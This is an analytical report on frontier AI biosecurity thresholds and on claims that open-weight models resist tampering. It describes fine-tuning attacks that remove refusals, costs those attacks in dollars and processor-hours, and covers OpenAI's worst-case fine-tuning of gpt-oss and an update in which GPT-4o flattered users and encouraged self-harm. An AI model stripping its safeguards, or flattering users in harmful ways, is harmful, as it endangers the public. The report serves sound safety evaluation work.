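Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and judged it against two thresholds, CB-1 for making existing chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it no longer claims that the model lacks them and instead relies on safeguards around the model. It still argues that the model falls short of CB-2.

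To argue its case on CB-2, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, in which it had found weaknesses it considered disqualifying. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them, and Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. The company still gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models, so the model's safety doesn't depend only on the claim that it lacks the capability.

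In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it placed Opus 5 between the same two thresholds. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos didn't pass a threshold and Opus 5 is about as capable, then Opus 5 doesn't pass it either. He finds this sensible. But any error in the judgement about Mythos 5 carries over to the later ones.

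The conclusion also depends on the wording of the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the outside tracker ConductAtlas, reports that Anthropic's safety policy once described CB-2 in terms of helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In the newer version, the test is whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold among its recent changes. If the tracker is right, the newer threshold sounds harder to meet, and a model could fall short of it while still giving expert teams considerable help.

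Tampering evidence could strengthen or weaken the CB-2 claim. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 checks its own work unproductively and tends to over-engineer. These weaknesses look more like bad habits than missing knowledge, and filtering the training data wouldn't produce or preserve them. A user might correct some of them without changing the weights, by giving good instructions or using software that breaks up the work. Fine-tuning the model on examples of well-judged research would be a good way to test how hard they are to remove. If they disappeared after a few hundred examples, the developer should not count on them to keep the model below the threshold.

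That experiment would be much harder to run than a tampering test on WMDP-Bio, because few people could write the examples and someone would have to judge the results. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* highlights how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on labor-intensive evaluations. Software can score a multiple-choice test after every hundred steps of a dozen attacks, but experts can't spend days assessing a model's research plans that often. A developer could instead run one strong fine-tuning attack, have experts assess the model before and after it, and use automated tests to decide when a second assessment is worth the experts' time.

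## Using the evidence when the weights are released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can tamper with the model in the same ways that evaluators do to test it. It then no longer matters whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or adds new knowledge, because an attacker ends up with the same dangerous model either way.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". When an open-weight model passes a tampering test, the developer can therefore claim only that making it dangerous would take more resources than the testers used. Attackers may use more. They can also wait for attack methods to improve, since the weights they downloaded will not change.

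The developer has few ways to respond after releasing the weights. Anyone running their own copy can switch off filters on its input and output. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that work during or after fine-tuning require the developer to control the fine-tuning, so after release only the protection already in the weights remains. The developer also can't recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the closed-weight model GPT-4o, then returned to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

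Sharing makes the problem worse, because only the first attacker has to pay for the tampering. If tampering with a model costs $10,000, someone with $1,000 can't do it, but they can use the modified version once someone else publishes it. People already share models modified to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer's claim should therefore assume the budget of the best-funded person likely to publish a modified version, which may be much larger than the budget of the person who later misuses it.

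### The price of the longest attack on a filtered model

The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. Amazon's cloud service rents H200s for as little as $5.97 an hour each, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which listed that rate until a revision due in October 2026. At that price, the attack costs

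34 × $5.97 ≈ $203.

AWS rents these processors in groups of eight, so an attacker who used two and left six idle would pay about $812. Smaller companies rent out smaller groups. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that rented four for $18.37 an hour. At that rate, the attack's 34 processor-hours would cost $156. Jarvislabs, which itself rents out processors, compares providers in *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) and gives a range of $3.82 to $10.60 per processor-hour, or $130 to $360 for the attack.

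These prices change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to which H200 rents have risen 160% since January 2026. If AWS's price had followed that trend, the attack would have cost about $78 in January. A developer who states an attack budget in dollars should therefore also give the type of processor and the number of processor-hours.

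O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. At AWS's price, running 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 adds about $180, which would stop very few people who had got that far. Larger models cost more to attack because the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the same attack on a 70-billion-weight model would cost only about $2,000.

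Safeguards can't make an attack cost more than training a new model, because the attacker could train one instead. O'Brien and colleagues spent 15,600 processor-hours pretraining each model, which would cost about $81,000 at AWS's US rate of $5.19 an hour for the slightly older H100 processor. An attacker with that much money and a suitable collection of text could train a similar model without any filtering. The developer of such a small model therefore can't claim that it would withstand an attacker with $200,000, however good the filter was.

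### Whether data would hold attackers back

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data, rather than computing, may become the main obstacle for attackers. Their attack used documents from the makers of WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, about a thousand times the price of the computing. They suggest that assembling good data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and that truly hazardous material would be even harder to obtain.

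The comparison probably exaggerates the cost of attack data for the kind of knowledge WMDP tests, which could be well below $200,000. That sum also paid for work on chemistry and cybersecurity and for experts to write thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need for training. The biology documents themselves were scientific papers. But the hazardous details that WMDP leaves out, which would actually help someone build a weapon, might not appear in any published paper, so data containing them could cost well over $200,000.

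An attacker can also reuse a good dataset on every new model, but has to pay for computing each time. Anyone who obtains a copy doesn't have to assemble the data themselves. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern when they chose not to publish the documents that their filter removed.

Nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of fine-tuning on it. Researchers could study this on a harmless subject by giving several teams different budgets, such as $500, $5,000 and $50,000, to assemble training data for the same filtered model. If the model learned nearly as much from the cheapest dataset as from the most expensive one, the need for data would be a weak barrier to attackers. Until someone has done this, a developer shouldn't count the cost of data towards the cost of an attack.

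### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked research models with a budget of a few hundred dollars. OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more. A million dollars would pay for nearly 5,000 runs of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The attacker OpenAI assumed could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

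The team first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while working through specialist tasks. The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, other public question sets, and data OpenAI had built with outside experts. They had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.

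OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that rarely refuses. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too.

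The fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, who got 20%. So gpt-oss did not resist tampering, and OpenAI's argument depends on how capable the model was afterwards. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. Despite the practice with o3's mistakes, it also scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in protocols. On four more tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

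Training on 264 hacking puzzles produced almost no improvement. The original model had never refused such tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly and used tools clumsily. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Retrying helped on the professional-level puzzles, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

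According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either field, even after this training.

This is a much more demanding test than checking whether the released model refuses, but it still gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were fairly small and their software tools basic. They also relied mostly on reinforcement learning, whose failures are weak evidence that a capability is missing. They didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, although they recognise that it might have added more than reinforcement learning did. That is the most important attack to try if a developer wants to claim that knowledge is missing.

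Wallace and colleagues have some evidence that attackers may not quickly gain much by restoring biology text that was filtered out of a model's pretraining data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities. Once the team had removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The evidence is weak, since halving the text leaves a model with plenty to learn from, and restoring documents that it has never seen could have a larger effect. Casper and colleagues instead infer from the same result that filtering may work or fail depending on how a developer does it.

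### What an outside reviewer objected to

OpenAI had outsiders review the method before the release, including METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models. METR reviewed an early draft, a description of the training data, and records of a trial run on o4-mini, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR counted eight. OpenAI adopted more of the suggestions for strengthening the fine-tuning (five of seven) than for adding tests (two of six).

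METR's main objection is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for what counts as High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. When METR raised this a second time, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check that o3 was below the High threshold.

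That gap is serious because o3 may have been close to the threshold. METR notes that o3 had beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for calling both models safe therefore depended on that one test, and an earlier version of it had errors that made models look better than they were. OpenAI corrected the errors and reran all the models at METR's request. It also added a test based on unpublished protocols, on which o3 again scored below the experts.

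The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which other people could develop further. Without meaning any harm, the start-up would have paid for most of the training an attacker needs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

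### The argument that a release adds little

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. A developer can use this question to argue for releasing even a model that could do harm:

added risk = risk with the new model available − risk from everything already available

Releasing a model's weights adds little risk if attackers can already download something equally useful. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison with what is already available more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights.

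The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model tested. It matched Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and clearly beat all three other models on the new test of unpublished protocols. But the team hadn't fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so some of that lead came from the extra work on gpt-oss. In a fairer comparison, which used the released gpt-oss without web search, at least one other open model scored about as well or better on most tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of risk.

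Unlike an inability argument, an added-risk argument doesn't require the model to be incapable of helping someone cause harm. It could justify releasing a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already public. But it might fail for a harmless model that was far better at biology than any other open model, even though an inability argument would succeed.

To argue that releasing a new model wouldn't add risk, the developer has to show that turning it into a useful weapon-building assistant costs at least as much as doing the same with the best model already available. A filtered model could easily meet that standard while good unfiltered models are free to download, even if a $200 attack restored some of its knowledge. But the filter wouldn't yet make the public much safer, because attackers would use an unfiltered model instead. It would help more if other developers filtered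 their models too. If the new model reasons much better than existing ones, an attacker could also combine its reasoning with facts from an older model, so testers should measure what the models can do together as well.

The main weakness of the argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each scoring three points higher on a dangerous-capability test than the best open model before it. Each developer can say that its release adds little, but together the releases raise the best open model's score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. A fixed upper limit would stop the sequence, as long as developers published it in advance and didn't raise it when a model came close.

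Test scores can also miss part of the risk that a release adds. Wallace and colleagues mention that models with equal scores may differ in how often they invent facts and in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. A small model that runs on a laptop could add considerable risk even if it scores no higher than the large models already available.

### What a case for open release has to state

A claim about cost is meaningful only if the developer says whose cost it is and how long the claim should hold. A complete version might look like this:

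| Part of the claim | What the developer has to state | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skills, data, tools and other models within reach | A few people who can fine-tune models and use published papers and a search engine |
| Budget | Computing in processor-hours and dollars, including work that others may publish | 670 H200 hours, or about $4,000 |
| Time span | How long after release the claim should hold | Two years |
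| Outcome | The tests, and the score that counts as dangerous, published before testing begins | Below a stated expert score on three named tests |
| Margin | How far the testers' attacks exceeded the attacker's budget | 20 times |

The margin has to cover any reason a real attack might need fewer resources than the testers' attack did. In the example, the developer assumes that better methods halve the resources needed for a given attack each year, which gives a factor of four over two years. It then allows a further factor of five in case the testers chose poor settings or missed a better attack. These factors are invented, but something like the second is clearly necessary, because independent researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had survived their inventors' own attacks.

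With a margin of 20, a claim about an attacker with $4,000 requires a test that costs $80,000. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models cost about that much, so $4,000 is roughly the largest attacker budget that a developer could claim for a model of that size. Their longest attack cost about $203, so with the same margin their evidence only supports a claim about an attacker with about $10. Even for that claim, the developer would have to set the score that counts as dangerous somewhat above chance, because the filtered models had learned a little by the end of the attack.

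Developers can claim that larger models resist attackers with bigger budgets, because these models cost more to train from scratch. But testing such claims is also much more expensive, and a developer that wants to be confident about an attacker with a million dollars would have to spend many millions. Wallace and colleagues tested at the attacker's assumed budget and did not report spending more than that. Their safety margin came from the test results, in which the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, a model OpenAI had placed below the threshold. That could be enough if readers knew how far below the threshold o3 was.

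The time span is the hardest part to defend. When the two years in the example are over, copies of the open-weight model will still be in use and attacks on it will be cheaper. The developer therefore has to argue before release that the model will still be acceptable after the claim about cost has expired. It could argue that other open models will offer the same help by then. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. But this is the added-risk argument again, and if every developer relied on it, each would be using the others' future releases to justify its own. Better protection against biological attacks, which Wallace and colleagues call for, would be a sounder reason if the developer could show it would arrive in time.

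A developer can at least delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, starting with partial access. For example, the developer could first host the model and let selected outsiders fine-tune it, with a reward for anyone who gets it past the published threshold. If someone did so cheaply, the developer could still withhold the weights.
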